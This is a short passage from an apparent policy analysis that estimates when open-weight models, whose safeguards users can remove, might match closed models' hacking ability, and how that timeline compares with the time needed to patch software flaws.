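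GPT-5.5 may not be the right end point for measuring the lead, because the developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and block accounts, while users can remove such safeguards from an open-weight model. Open models have also been approaching Mythos Preview's cyber results. If they trail closed models by three to ten months in hacking, as they do in general capability, attackers would have a comparable model without safeguards sometime between the summer of 2026 and early 2027. In the example, that is enough time to fix between half and all of the flaws. But software in old medical devices or factory machines often takes much longer than eight weeks to update, and nobody will ever write a fix for some of it.
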